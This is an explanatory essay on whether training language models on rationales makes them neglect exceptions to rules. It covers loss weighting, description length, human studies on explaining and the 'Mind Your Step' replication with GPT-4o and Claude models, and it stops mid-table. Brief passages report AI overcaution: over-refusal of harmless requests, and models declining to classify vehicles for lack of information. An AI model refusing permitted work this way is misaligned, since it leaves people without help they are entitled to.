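# Does training language models to explain themselves make them overgeneralize and ignore exceptions?

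## What it means to train a model on explanations, and how to tell whether it ignores exceptions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with the responses they want, adjusting the network's weights to make those responses more probable. A response can be just an answer, or it can include a rationale, which is an explanation of the answer written by a person or another model.

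Explanations give a model more to learn from than bare answers do, but training on them may have a drawback. Explanations tend to appeal to general patterns, and many patterns have exceptions, meaning cases whose correct answer differs from what the prevailing rule predicts. People who explain what they are learning learn more slowly when the pattern has exceptions. Language models might similarly overgeneralize, applying a rule even to its exceptions. Testing whether they do requires first defining what the training consists of and what counts as ignoring an exception.

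### Different procedures that go by one name

The simplest way to get an explanation from a model is to ask it to reason before it answers. The model then writes a chain of thought followed by the answer, whereas in direct answering it writes no reasoning first. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any change in how it handles exceptions comes from the extra text before that one answer. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* that chain of thought became popular as a prompting technique and that developers now also use it widely as training material.

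Rationale-augmented fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, describe the usual method, which puts a rationale between each question and its answer and trains the model to produce the rationale and the answer as one piece of text. They compare this with label-only training, which uses the same questions, correct answers and settings but no rationales. This comparison mixes two differences, because the two models have different weights and only one of them writes out its reasoning before it answers.

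In self-rationalization, the explanation often comes after the answer. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) use this order in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, as does *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which trains a small video model to answer and then justify the answer in a sentence or two. An explanation written after the answer cannot help the model work it out. A user can even cut the output off after the answer, as Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) observe in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. If such a model handles exceptions differently from a label-only model, the difference must come from the weights. The answer-first order is therefore a cleaner test of what *training* on explanations does than an order in which the model explains before it answers.

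Distillation trains a smaller or weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher writes the rationale, which can come before or after the answer. Two common practices matter for exceptions. First, the teacher is often given the answer before it writes the explanation. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ask the teacher to think step by step about why the answer is the given one. For an exception, the teacher may make up a reason to fit. Second, rationales are filtered. Zhu and colleagues let the teacher try each question up to ten times and keep only rationales that lead to the correct answer. If the teacher tends to miss exceptions, this filter will remove more of them, and the student will train on data with fewer exceptions than the original set had.

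In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own reasoning and answer without a written rationale to copy, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Most reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer, are trained in this general way. *DICE* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives two points when the format and the answer are both right, one point when only one of them is, and none otherwise. The reasoning text earns no points directly. If exceptions make up 2% of the training questions, a model whose reasoning never checks for them can still get full points on the other 98%.

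"Explaining itself" can also mean that a model reports on its own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state which features of an input influenced their behavior, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains them to explain their internal representations and mechanisms. The goal in this work is an accurate report, so a model that overgeneralizes a rule would count as a success if it reported that rule accurately.

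### What the training loss rewards

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the correct answer, *r* for the rationale, and *p* for the probability that the model assigns. In label-only training the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct answer probability 1, and about 2.3 (in natural logarithms) when it gives it probability 0.1. With a rationale in the example, the loss gains a term. For the rationale-first order it is

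$$L_{\text{rationale first}} = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

and for the answer-first order

$$L_{\text{answer first}} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

The answer-first loss is the label-only loss plus a term for explaining the answer afterwards. That extra term can affect answers only because both terms adjust the same weights. The rationale-first loss has no term for answering from the question alone. Instead, the model practices answering from a question and a rationale together. During training the rationale is always the good one from the dataset, but at test time the model writes its own. Chen and colleagues worry that the answer then comes to depend more on the rationale than on the question, so that a small mistake in the reasoning makes the answer wrong. With exceptions, the likely mistake is an omission. The model states the general rule but leaves out the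 condition that suspends it, and the wrong answer follows logically from the incomplete rule.

Each of these terms is itself a sum over tokens. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out the standard version, in which every token of the response counts equally. Equal weighting is the natural default, according to *VCORE* (2025), because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient (the direction in which training should move the weights) for the loss over the whole population of examples. Now take a rationale of 60 tokens and an answer of one token, and average:

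$$L = \frac{1}{61}\left(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_{60} + \ell_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

The answer carries 1/61 of the weight, or about 1.6%, and would account for the same share of the total loss if every token had the same loss. The share can be even smaller in real data. Li and colleagues report roughly 25 formatting tokens and 135 rationale tokens for every answer token in a mathematics dataset, which makes the answer 1/161 of the tokens. Shi and colleagues worry that training on such data neglects the short part that determines whether the response is right. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) raises the same concern about vision models, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) raises it about safety classifiers, which write paragraphs of deliberation before the one word that matters, "safe" or "unsafe".

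Regular and exceptional answers both shrink to 1/61 of the weight, so dilution by itself predicts slower learning of all answers. It doesn't explain why a model would learn exceptions less well than regular answers. That would require something else, such as rationales that keep repeating the rule and so support only the regular answers.

A token's weight in the loss also differs from how much the model learns from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the gradient at the model's output for the correct token is that token's current probability minus one, so a token the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no learning. Much of a rationale consists of such tokens, and *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) attributes the main training signal to a minority with high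 loss. Suppose the 60 rationale tokens have an average loss of 0.05 each, or 3.0 in total, and the model gives the exceptional answer a probability of only 0.1. The answer's loss is then 2.3, which is 43% of the total loss of 5.3, although the answer has only 1.6% of the weight. If the developers sum the token losses instead of averaging them, as in the formula that Shi and colleagues print, the rationale adds terms to the loss without reducing the answer's own term.

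The rationale may also be where the model learns about the exception. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives a theory of how many examples a learner needs to tell the true procedure from a false one when training penalizes errors in the reasoning but the test penalizes only errors in the final answer. Suppose the true procedure has exceptions in 2% of cases, and a rival applies the rule everywhere. Their answers then differ in only 2% of cases. But if correct reasoning visibly checks for the exception in half of all cases, and the rival's never does, the two differ in half of all cases once the reasoning is included. The paper's measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that two procedures agree on both reasoning and answer, is then 0.69, compared with 0.02 for answers alone. The number of examples needed falls in proportion, to about one thirty-fourth.

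That gain depends entirely on what the rationales contain. If they restate the rule in regular cases and mention the exception only where it applies, both the reasoning and the answers differ in the same 2% of cases, and the measure stays at 0.02. It cannot fall below that, so this theory predicts that explanations do no harm as long as every training rationale is correct. Any harm has to come from something the theory leaves out, such as bad rationales or a training process that settles on the rule early and never fully learns the exceptions.

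### Three ways to get an exception wrong

Suppose a museum closes on Mondays, except on public holidays. The training data include a question about Easter Monday, with the answer "open". If the trained model answers that the museum is closed on Easter Monday, it has failed to learn an exception that it saw in training. Asking the model the training questions again tests for this failure.

Suppose instead that the model answers correctly for Easter Monday and every other holiday in the data, but then answers "closed" for a holiday Monday that the data left out. It has applied the rule to an unseen exception. This is a failure only if the model could have predicted the exception from a condition in the data or from knowledge it already had. If the museum once opened on an ordinary Monday for a film crew, nobody could have predicted that from the other dates, and "closed" would have been the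 best guess. Tests on unseen exceptions therefore need exceptions that the model could have predicted.

The remaining failure is poor judgment. Suppose the museum admits nobody after five o'clock, and at five past a parent arrives whose child is still inside. No one wrote an exception for this, but a sensible attendant would open the door. A model that turns the parent away has judged badly, even though it hasn't forgotten anything or misread a pattern. Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is a similar failure. The correct answer in these cases comes from people's considered opinions, which can differ, so a researcher has to collect those opinions before scoring the model.

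Evidence about one of these failures is weak evidence about the others. More passes over the data may help a model that forgot Easter Monday but not help it with the holiday that never appeared in the data. A model could also get every holiday right and still leave the parent outside.

### The exception gap

A single number helps to compare models. The exception gap is accuracy on the cases that follow the rule minus accuracy on the exceptions:

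$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{regular}} - A_{\text{exception}}$$

On a test where 80% of the items are regular and 20% are exceptions, a model that scores 90% on both kinds has an overall accuracy of 90% and no gap between the two scores. A model that scores 100% on the regular items and 50% on the exceptions also has an overall accuracy of 90% (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50), but its gap is 50 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles exceptions, especially when they are rare. If exceptions make up 1% of the test, a model can miss every one and still score 99%.

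Ross and colleagues use a measure of the same form, subtracting accuracy on "hard" cases from accuracy on "easy" ones, where spurious correlations point to the right answer. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. The resemblance is useful, but a spurious correlation was never a good rule, whereas the rule that the museum closes on Mondays is. Learning to distrust a bad cue is different from keeping a good rule along with its exceptions.

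The gap alone can mislead about the effect of training, because training on explanations may make a model better or worse at everything, for reasons unrelated to exceptions. The invented figures below start with a model trained only on labels and show three possible results of adding explanations, always with eight regular items for every two exceptions.

| Model | Regular items | Exceptions | Overall | Gap |
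|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | 90% | 70% | 86% | 20 points |
| With explanations: worse at everything | 80% | 60% | 76% | 20 points |
| With explanations: exceptions sacrificed | 96% | 46% | 86% | 50 points |
| With explanations: only regular items improve | 100% | 70% | 94% | 30 points |

A fair test compares the change on exceptions with the change on regular items. If the hypothesis is right, exceptions should get worse while regular items hold steady or improve, and only the row with the sacrificed exceptions shows this pattern. A researcher who looked only at exceptions might blame overgeneralization for the ten-point loss in the model that got worse at everything, although its regular items fell just as far. One who looked only at the gap between the two would wrongly see a problem in the last row, where the model did no worse on exceptions.

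Accuracy on exceptions matters in itself, not only the gap. With two possible answers, a model that guesses gets about half the exceptions right, and a model that always applies the rule gets none. A score well below 50% therefore suggests that the model is applying the rule, while a score near 50% may only mean that it doesn't know the answers. Scores based on few exceptions are also unreliable, because on a test with only two, one mistake moves the score by 50 percentage points. Finally, rationale-first training changes both the model's weights and the text before its answer, so a careful experiment tests each trained model both with a chain of thought and with direct answering.

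### A short rule, a rule with a list, or a memory for everything

A learner may drop exceptions because storing them takes memory. Psychologists describe this trade-off in people with the rule-plus-exception model. *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998) illustrates it with nine training items, five in category A and four in category B. Each item has four features, each with the value 1 or 2. The rule "1 on the first feature means A, 2 means B" sorts seven of the nine correctly. It fails on 2111, which belongs to A, and on 1122, which belongs to B. A learner can adopt the rule and store those two cases separately. In rival theories, known as exemplar models, people store the items they have met and judge new ones by their similarity to those items.

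A learner can store an exception by remembering only part of the item. In the same example, it may remember only that items with a 2 in the first position and 1s in the last two belong to A. This is enough to classify 2111 correctly, but it also puts the unseen item 2211 into A, against the rule. How a learner stores an exception therefore affects how it classifies items it hasn't seen.

The principle of minimum description length puts a price on each strategy. It prefers the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

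$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where |*H*| is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down and |*D*:*H*| is the number needed to write down the data once the hypothesis is known. Minimizing the first term alone yields an over-general hypothesis that fits the data badly, as *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) notes. Minimizing the second alone permits memorizing everything.

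In the example of eight regular items and two exceptions, suppose the rule takes 5 bits to write down and each stored case takes 12. A learner that gives the rule an 80% chance of holding for each item needs 0.32 bits for each regular item and 2.32 bits for each exception, or 7.2 bits for all ten. If every item appears three times, the bare rule takes the fewest bits, at 5 + 21.7 = 26.7, compared with 5 + 24 = 29 for the rule with two stored exceptions and 120 for memorizing all ten items. If every item appears ten times, the bare rule takes 77 bits and the other two totals stay the same, so storing the exceptions takes the fewest. A learner that drops exceptions after little exposure may therefore be making a reasonable trade-off, but dropping them is harder to justify after long exposure.

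Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that, for a neural network, the second term is the ordinary training loss. Standard fine-tuning has no term for the length of the hypothesis, so nothing in the loss prevents a network from memorizing every item. Any preference for short rules has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's structure or the order in which it learns things during training.

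When the training data includes rationales, the model has to predict their text as well. Eight rationales that repeat one rule are easier to predict for a network that represents the rule, so training further favors representing it. The other two rationales could help or hinder the model in learning the exceptions. "It is a public holiday, so the museum is open" turns the exception into a short rule that also covers holidays missing from the training data. A forced justification that gives no such condition only adds more text to memorize.

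## How explaining changes what people learn when a rule has exceptions

The idea that explaining leads learners to neglect exceptions comes from research on people. Psychologists have known since the late 1980s that students who explain material to themselves often learn it better, but they disagreed about why. Explaining might raise attention or motivation, or show learners what they haven't understood. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) proposed that explaining makes learners try to fit each case under a general pattern, preferably one that covers as many cases as possible.

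The philosophers of science Michael Friedman, in 1974, and Philip Kitcher, in the 1980s, argued that a good explanation uses a single pattern to account for many different facts. If Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone else, the same pattern explains many other illnesses. Williams and Lombrozo used this theory to predict how explaining affects a learner. They expected that someone who has to explain why something is true will look for a pattern, and will prefer one with few or no exceptions. They call this the subsumptive constraints account, though "unifying-pattern account" is a plainer name.

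Their first experiment used pictures of eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". The obvious rule was that glorps have square bodies and drents round ones, which was right for six of the eight. A subtler rule, that glorps have pointy feet and drents flat ones, was right for all eight, but it was hard to spot because no two robots had feet of the same shape. Half of the 150 participants explained why each robot might be of its type, and the other half described it. Of the 75 explainers, 26 found the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Another 40 describers settled for the body rule. The describers had mentioned the robots' feet more often than the explainers did, so they hadn't just overlooked them. The describers also remembered the robots that fit the body rule better than the explainers did.

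Explaining helped here because there was a rule without exceptions to find. Williams and Lombrozo pointed out that explaining should do harm where no such rule exists, and suggested that conspiracy theories and stereotypes might arise this way.

### Ten vehicles and an unreliable pattern

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested that prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation*. In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up kinds, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle was a short list of features, which later made the task easy to give to language models. One feature was a color that no other vehicle had. Another suited the vehicle to a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". The remaining three (transmission, seat covers and number of doors) didn't help with the sorting.

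Participants guessed each vehicle's kind, saw the right answer and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half of them explained aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez. The others said aloud whatever they were thinking, so that both groups were talking. Each participant went through the ten vehicles repeatedly until they got all of them right in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

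For half the people in each group, the climate pattern had no exceptions, so every cold-climate vehicle was a Dax. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern. Each vehicle had its own color, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorizing which of the ten colors went with which category.

The two exceptions also changed from round to round. In each one, the researchers picked a Dax and a Kez at random and swapped their climate features, so the blue Dax might drive on glaciers in one round and in jungles in the next. This is unusual for a test of exceptions, because a participant who memorized that the blue one was an exception could find it following the rule again a round later. Using climate alone gave eight right answers out of ten. To get all ten, people had to know the colors and trust them over the climate. The experiment shows how long people keep using an unreliable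 pattern when a tedious but certain method is available. It is weaker evidence about whether they can keep a good rule and learn a fixed list of exceptions to it.

With the unreliable pattern, 52% of the explainers never got all ten vehicles right, compared with 25% of the people who thought aloud. Explainers also needed more rounds on average (*d* = 0.38, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations). With the reliable pattern, explainers tended to learn faster (*d* = 0.26), but that difference could easily be chance. Its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if explaining had no effect, was .16, above the conventional threshold of .05. Explaining's effect did differ between the two patterns by that standard. If explaining were merely tiring or distracting, it should have slowed people down with the reliable pattern too.

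To find out what the explainers had learned, the researchers then presented single features, such as "blue" or "heavily insulated", and asked which kind of vehicle had them. Explainers made fewer errors than the other group on the climate features (*d* = 0.40) and more on the colors (*d* = 0.31). A further test made participants choose between the two by pairing a color from one kind with a climate feature from the other. Explainers followed the climate feature more often, even when climate had pointed to the wrong kind for two in every ten vehicles during training. These tests support the unifying-pattern account better than the learning times do, because they show that explaining improved knowledge of the climate features but weakened knowledge of the colors.

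A computer error destroyed nearly all the voice recordings, so nobody can check what the explainers said when they met an exception. A rival interpretation is that a request to explain works as a hint, because people may assume that an experimenter wouldn't ask for reasons unless there were a pattern to find.

### Charity donors and fixed exceptions

The second experiment in *The Hazards of Explanation* dealt with the hint and kept the exceptions fixed. This time 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each individual had a name and a photograph, which were enough to identify them, and an age, a personality trait and two irrelevant facts. Age and personality both predicted giving. For some participants, the younger, more outgoing individuals rarely gave and the older, quieter ones often did.

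In the unreliable version, each of the two patterns had two exceptions, which were the same individuals throughout. The control group knew from the start that they would have to explain each individual's behavior later, so they had as much reason as the explainers to suspect a pattern. Only the explainers explained the behavior during study. All participants went through the ten individuals five times.

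Explaining had no detectable effect on errors when the patterns were reliable (*d* = 0.08). When the patterns were unreliable, explainers made more errors than the control group (*d* = 0.54), and the contrast between the two versions was again statistically significant. This is good evidence that the request to explain did not merely serve as a hint.

The researchers analyzed errors on the exceptions separately from errors on the individuals who fitted both patterns. Explainers made significantly more errors than the control group on the exceptions. They also made slightly more on the regular individuals, but that difference was not significant (*p* = .23). These two results don't establish that explaining impaired learning only for the exceptions, because a significant difference and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other. The direct test of whether they differed, the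 interaction between study method and type of item, gave *p* = .054, just above the usual .05 threshold.

The p-value of .054 narrowly misses the usual threshold of .05, but that threshold is a convention, and .054 is hardly weaker evidence than .049 would be. The experiment gives solid evidence that explaining makes people learn a set of cases less well when the patterns in it are unreliable. It gives weaker evidence that the harm falls mainly on the exceptions, because that claim rests on one borderline comparison.

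If explainers hold on to the rule, they should do better on the individuals who follow it, but here they did no better than the control group. The gap between these individuals and the exceptions seems to have widened only because explainers did worse on the exceptions. Williams and colleagues suggest that explainers switched between age and personality when one of them failed, instead of giving up on patterns. Switching alone can't explain why they did no better on individuals who fit both patterns, because either pattern gives the right answer for them. It would also have had to hinder explainers in some other way, such as by taking up time while they learned the new pattern.

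It is also unclear how long the harm lasts. In this experiment, explainers made more errors on exceptions by the second round and still did in the fifth. *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011) used an earlier version of the charity task, with one pattern and two fixed exceptions. It compared errors on the same two individuals, who followed the pattern in one condition and broke it in the other. With 188 participants tested by then, the effect of explaining in the first two rounds depended on whether the pattern was reliable, but the direct comparison on exceptions reached only *p* = .085. The harm shrank over the remaining rounds, and tests after the training found no effect of explaining.

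The harm from explaining might fade because learners ignore exceptions at first, then memorize them once repeated errors make that worthwhile. In that case, explaining delays the learning of exceptions but doesn't prevent it. The two charity experiments can't settle whether this is true, because they used different numbers of patterns and rounds. They also don't independently confirm each other, since the 2011 work was a preliminary version of the research published in 2013.

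### The pull of what people already believe

Learners see only some of the cases a pattern might cover, so they have to use what they already know to estimate how broad it is. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, reasoned that explaining should therefore make people rely more on prior knowledge. They gave some participants robots with meaningless labels and others the same robots labeled "indoor" and "outdoor", which hinted that the shape of the feet might matter. Explaining and the helpful labels together increased discovery of the foot pattern by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explainers were more likely than the control group to find the pattern that made sense to them, but no more likely to find several patterns.

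This can work against exceptions. *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood* (Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2017) reports the effect in a study of 114 five-year-olds. The children watched an experimenter put eight blocks on a machine that played music for some of them. After each block, a child either explained why the machine had or hadn't played, or just reported what had happened. In the first study, one color rule fitted all eight blocks and another fitted six. When the two rules gave different answers to test questions, explainers followed the rule that fitted all eight blocks 67% of the time and the other children 49% of the time, much as the adults had done with the robots.

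In the third study, the researchers gave the rule with exceptions an advantage by matching it to what children this age tend to expect, which is that big, heavy things will set off a machine. Size predicted the music for six of the eight blocks, while the color of a band around the block predicted it for all eight. On questions where the two rules gave different answers, the children who only reported the outcome followed the color rule 89% of the time, and the children who explained it did so 61% of the time. Explaining had made the children more willing to accept a rule with exceptions, though most of their answers still followed the color rule.

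Forgetting can't account for this, because all eight blocks stayed on the table, sorted into those that had played music and those that hadn't. The children's explanations give some idea of what happened. Most of the early ones were about size. When the two exceptions appeared, 44% of the children switched to explanations about color. Explanations about size became more common again as soon as blocks that fitted the size rule returned. This study had only 36 children, so the details are uncertain.

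The result points to a different kind of overgeneralization. In the vehicle task, the explainers had no better general rule available and could only have memorized the colors instead. The children did have a simple rule without exceptions, but explaining led them away from it because the other rule was more plausible.

### Why an exception makes an explanation worse

An exception might make an explanation less satisfying by making it less accurate at predicting what will happen, or by making it less simple and general. Exceptions usually do both, but predictable ones only make the explanation less simple and general. For example, "the museum closes on Mondays, except on public holidays" predicts every Monday correctly but is less simple than "the museum closes on Mondays".

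In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo separated the two reasons by showing participants pictures of eight imaginary creatures, some of which ate flies and some crabs. A subtle rule about the direction of the snout fitted all eight. An easier rule, that fly-eaters live on land and crab-eaters live in water, fitted six. For some participants the two exceptions to the easier rule had nothing in common, but for others both were green newborns in a nest, so "land or water, except for newborns" predicted every creature's diet. If explainers want only accurate prediction, the participants who could use this rule should have stopped looking for the snout rule.

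In the first experiment, which had 319 participants after exclusions for inattention, explainers found the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts (*p* = .03). The benefit of explaining was not detectably smaller when the exceptions were predictable. Kon and Lombrozo conclude that explainers want a simple pattern without exceptions and are not satisfied with perfect prediction alone.

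The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among the people who saw predictable exceptions, the benefit of explaining was not significant (*p* = .17). In a second experiment, with 103 people after exclusions, the overall effect was at the threshold of significance (*p* = .05), and the effect for predictable exceptions alone was again not significant (*p* = .1). The overall effect disappeared when the researchers included the excluded participants. Predictable exceptions may well satisfy some explainers, but too few for these experiments to detect.

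Other results from the same experiments suggest that people object less to exceptions they can predict. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the snout rule 2.39 points better as an explanation than the land-or-water rule when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.22 points better when the exceptions were newborns. Predictable exceptions were also easier to learn. Among people in the second experiment who had found only the land-or-water rule, those whose exceptions were newborns got about 70% of them right on their second pass. Those with arbitrary exceptions got about 27% right, so they were probably still applying the rule.

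### When explaining an exception leads to a better rule

In another robot experiment, Williams and Lombrozo tested whether it helps to explain the exceptions themselves. They showed 240 people all eight robots and then had each person work on two of them, either the two that broke the body rule or two that followed it. Of the 60 people who explained the exceptions, 26 discovered the foot rule, compared with 8 of the 60 who thought aloud about the same two robots. Yet most of those who thought aloud had probably noticed that the body rule had exceptions, judging by the 25 whose answers to a later question were recorded. Noticing the exceptions therefore seems to do little to help people find the foot rule unless they also try to explain them.

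Explaining regular robots helped nearly as much, with 22 of 60 people finding the foot rule. Explaining exceptions had a clear advantage in how accurately people sorted new robots, but not in the rules they reported.

The effect of explaining also depends on how many exceptions there are. Williams, Walker and Lombrozo (2012), in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, asked 275 people to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The correct method is to count how many average deviations a student's mark is above the class average. So a 70 in a class with an average of 66 and an average deviation of 2 ranks above an 86 in a class with an average of 80 and an average deviation of 6, because the 70 is two deviations above average and the 86 is only one. Most people expect the higher mark to rank first, or the mark that is further above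 its class average.

Participants studied five ranked pairs of students, of which either one or four contradicted their expectations. With four contradictions, people who explained the rankings moved further toward the correct method than people who wrote down their thoughts. With one contradiction, explaining made no significant difference, though the explainers improved slightly less. One possible reason is that explainers can dismiss a single exception as a clerical error, whereas four out of five are hard to dismiss that way. Among people who didn't explain, seeing more contradictions made no significant difference.

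These findings are compatible with the harm explaining did in the vehicle and charity tasks. In the robot and student-ranking tasks, a better rule covered the apparent exceptions, so the search for a pattern could succeed. The vehicle and charity tasks had no such rule, and looking for one left less time for the colors or names. Whether explaining an exception helps therefore depends on whether there is a reason for it that the learner can find, which the learner usually can't know in advance.

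### Replications and results from the classroom

The claim that explaining helps people find a rule has held up in a new task. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, asked 86 students to work out which fishing lures catch fish. The lures that worked had a pointy shape at the bottom. About 51% of the students who explained each result found the rule, compared with 19% of those who described it. The study comes from a different university, though Walker had worked with Lombrozo and Williams on earlier experiments.

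Brockbank and Walker also asked how explaining has this effect. When they showed participants a list of possible rules, people in both groups rated the correct one highly. After a second experiment, they concluded that explaining changes which ideas people come up with, not how they judge them. The lure rule had no exceptions, so the study doesn't replicate the harm. But if the conclusion also holds for unreliable patterns, explainers in the vehicle task may never have seriously considered memorizing the colors, and suggesting it might have helped them.

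Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran all three of the experiments above that found the harm. Their 2013 paper reviews related drawbacks found by other researchers. Needham and Begg reported in 1991 that people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems were better at solving similar problems but worse at remembering the ones they had studied. In a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz, students who had explained causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims with a plausible mechanism and to overlook evidence about what actually occurred together. Neither study tested exceptions to a rule, but both make it more plausible that explaining leads people to favor general accounts over particulars.

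Explaining material clearly helps students on average. The British Psychological Society describes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Kiran Bisra's team at Simon Fraser University. Students prompted to explain material to themselves scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student scored higher than about 71% of the comparison group.

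The type of prompt seems to make a difference. In the breakdown of the same meta-analysis in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), prompts to conceptualize the material had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.42 for prompts to justify something. These averages come from different studies with different students and subjects, so the prompts may not be the cause of the difference.

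In their meta-analysis, *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found that prompts to explain brought small to moderate gains on mathematics tests taken immediately afterwards. They found much less evidence that the gains last or appear reliably in ordinary classrooms.

We can't learn much about exceptions from either average. A theorem in school mathematics holds in every case it covers, so a student is right to look for the general pattern. Williams and colleagues similarly note in the 2013 paper that the benefits of leaning toward overgeneralization in mathematics and science can outweigh minor drawbacks.

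Grammar is a harder case because many of its rules have exceptions. Wylie, Koedinger and Mitamura (2009), in *Is Self-Explanation Always Better?*, studied the effect of adding prompts to explain to an English grammar tutoring program. Wylie, Sheng and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of adaptive prompted self-explanation on robust learning of second language grammar*, wrote that their previous work on second-language grammar had found no advantage for explaining over practice alone. One possible reason is that the rules have exceptions. Another is that people learn to use much of a language correctly through practice, without being able to state its rules, in which case explaining would add little even if the grammar had no exceptions.

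## The vehicle classification task given to language models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the vehicle task to three language models. They wanted to find out whether a chain of thought would slow the models down, as explaining had slowed people down. One of the researchers, Lombrozo, had helped design the original experiment.

The experiment did not update the models' weights, so a model could learn a vehicle's class only from earlier answers in its prompt. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of reasoning before answering, not of training on explanations.

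### Ten vehicles and up to 15 passes

Liu and colleagues made 240 lists of ten vehicles. Each vehicle belonged to Class A or Class B and had the same kinds of features as in the human experiment, except that a license plate rather than a color identified each vehicle. The climate feature agreed with the class 80% of the time.

The model read one description at a time, guessed the class and was told whether the guess was right. After all ten vehicles, the list began again in a new order. A run ended when the model got all ten right in one pass, or after 15 passes. The prompt kept every earlier description, answer and correction, so from the second pass on it contained the right answer to every question.

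For direct answering, the researchers told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". For chain-of-thought answering, they asked it to think step by step first. They also invited it to guess if unsure, because a model sometimes refused to answer for lack of information.

A model that looked up each plate would normally finish in two passes, one to collect the answers and one to repeat them. With direct answering, the models came close to that. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.3 and its Claude 3 Opus 2.4. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o averaged 12.5 passes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus 5.5. All three differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o often reached the limit of fifteen passes without ever getting all ten right, so its average would have been higher without the limit.

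### Why a score of eight out of ten suggests rule-following

Liu and colleagues also tracked how many vehicles GPT-4o got right on each pass. On the first pass it did better with a chain of thought than without, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model pick up a rule for vehicles it hasn't seen. But it got all ten right by the second or third pass when answering directly, while with a chain of thought it still got only about eight right after 15 passes.

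Following the climate rule would give eight correct answers, guessing would give five, and looking up the plates would give ten, so a model that gets stuck at eight is probably following the rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning biased GPT-4o toward the rule and away from the answers in its prompt.

That is probably correct, but the score is an average over many lists, and the paper doesn't report which vehicles GPT-4o got wrong. In the last pass, an average of eight out of ten means 200 errors over 100 lists, which contain 800 regular vehicles and 200 exceptions. If all the errors are on exceptions, the model gets 100% of the regular vehicles right and none of the exceptions, an exception gap of 100 points. If the errors fall at random, it gets 80% of each right and there is no gap.

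To tell these apart, a researcher would need the model's answer for every vehicle on every pass, with the exceptions marked. If GPT-4o was following the rule, it should have misclassified the same two vehicles pass after pass, classifying them by climate despite the corrective feedback.

Reading the model's reasoning would help, but it wouldn't replace these data, because the rule a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that required working out a pattern from a few examples. In one task, based on a small artificial language, models passed separate tests of both finding the rule and applying it on only about 5% of items, but their answers after a chain of thought were right on about 17%. A model can evidently reach the right answer without being able to state the right rule.

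### Telling the model to check the license plate

Liu and colleagues then added instructions to GPT-4o's prompt to see whether they could remove the deficit.

| Instruction | Runs | Average passes, direct answering | Average passes, chain of thought | Chain-of-thought runs that learned the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 2.9 | 12.5 | Not reported |
| Focus on the license plate | 30 | 4.17 | 10.47 | 11 of 30 |
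| Check for an earlier vehicle with the same plate | 15 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 14 of 15 |
| Both instructions | 15 | 2 | 2 | 15 of 15 |

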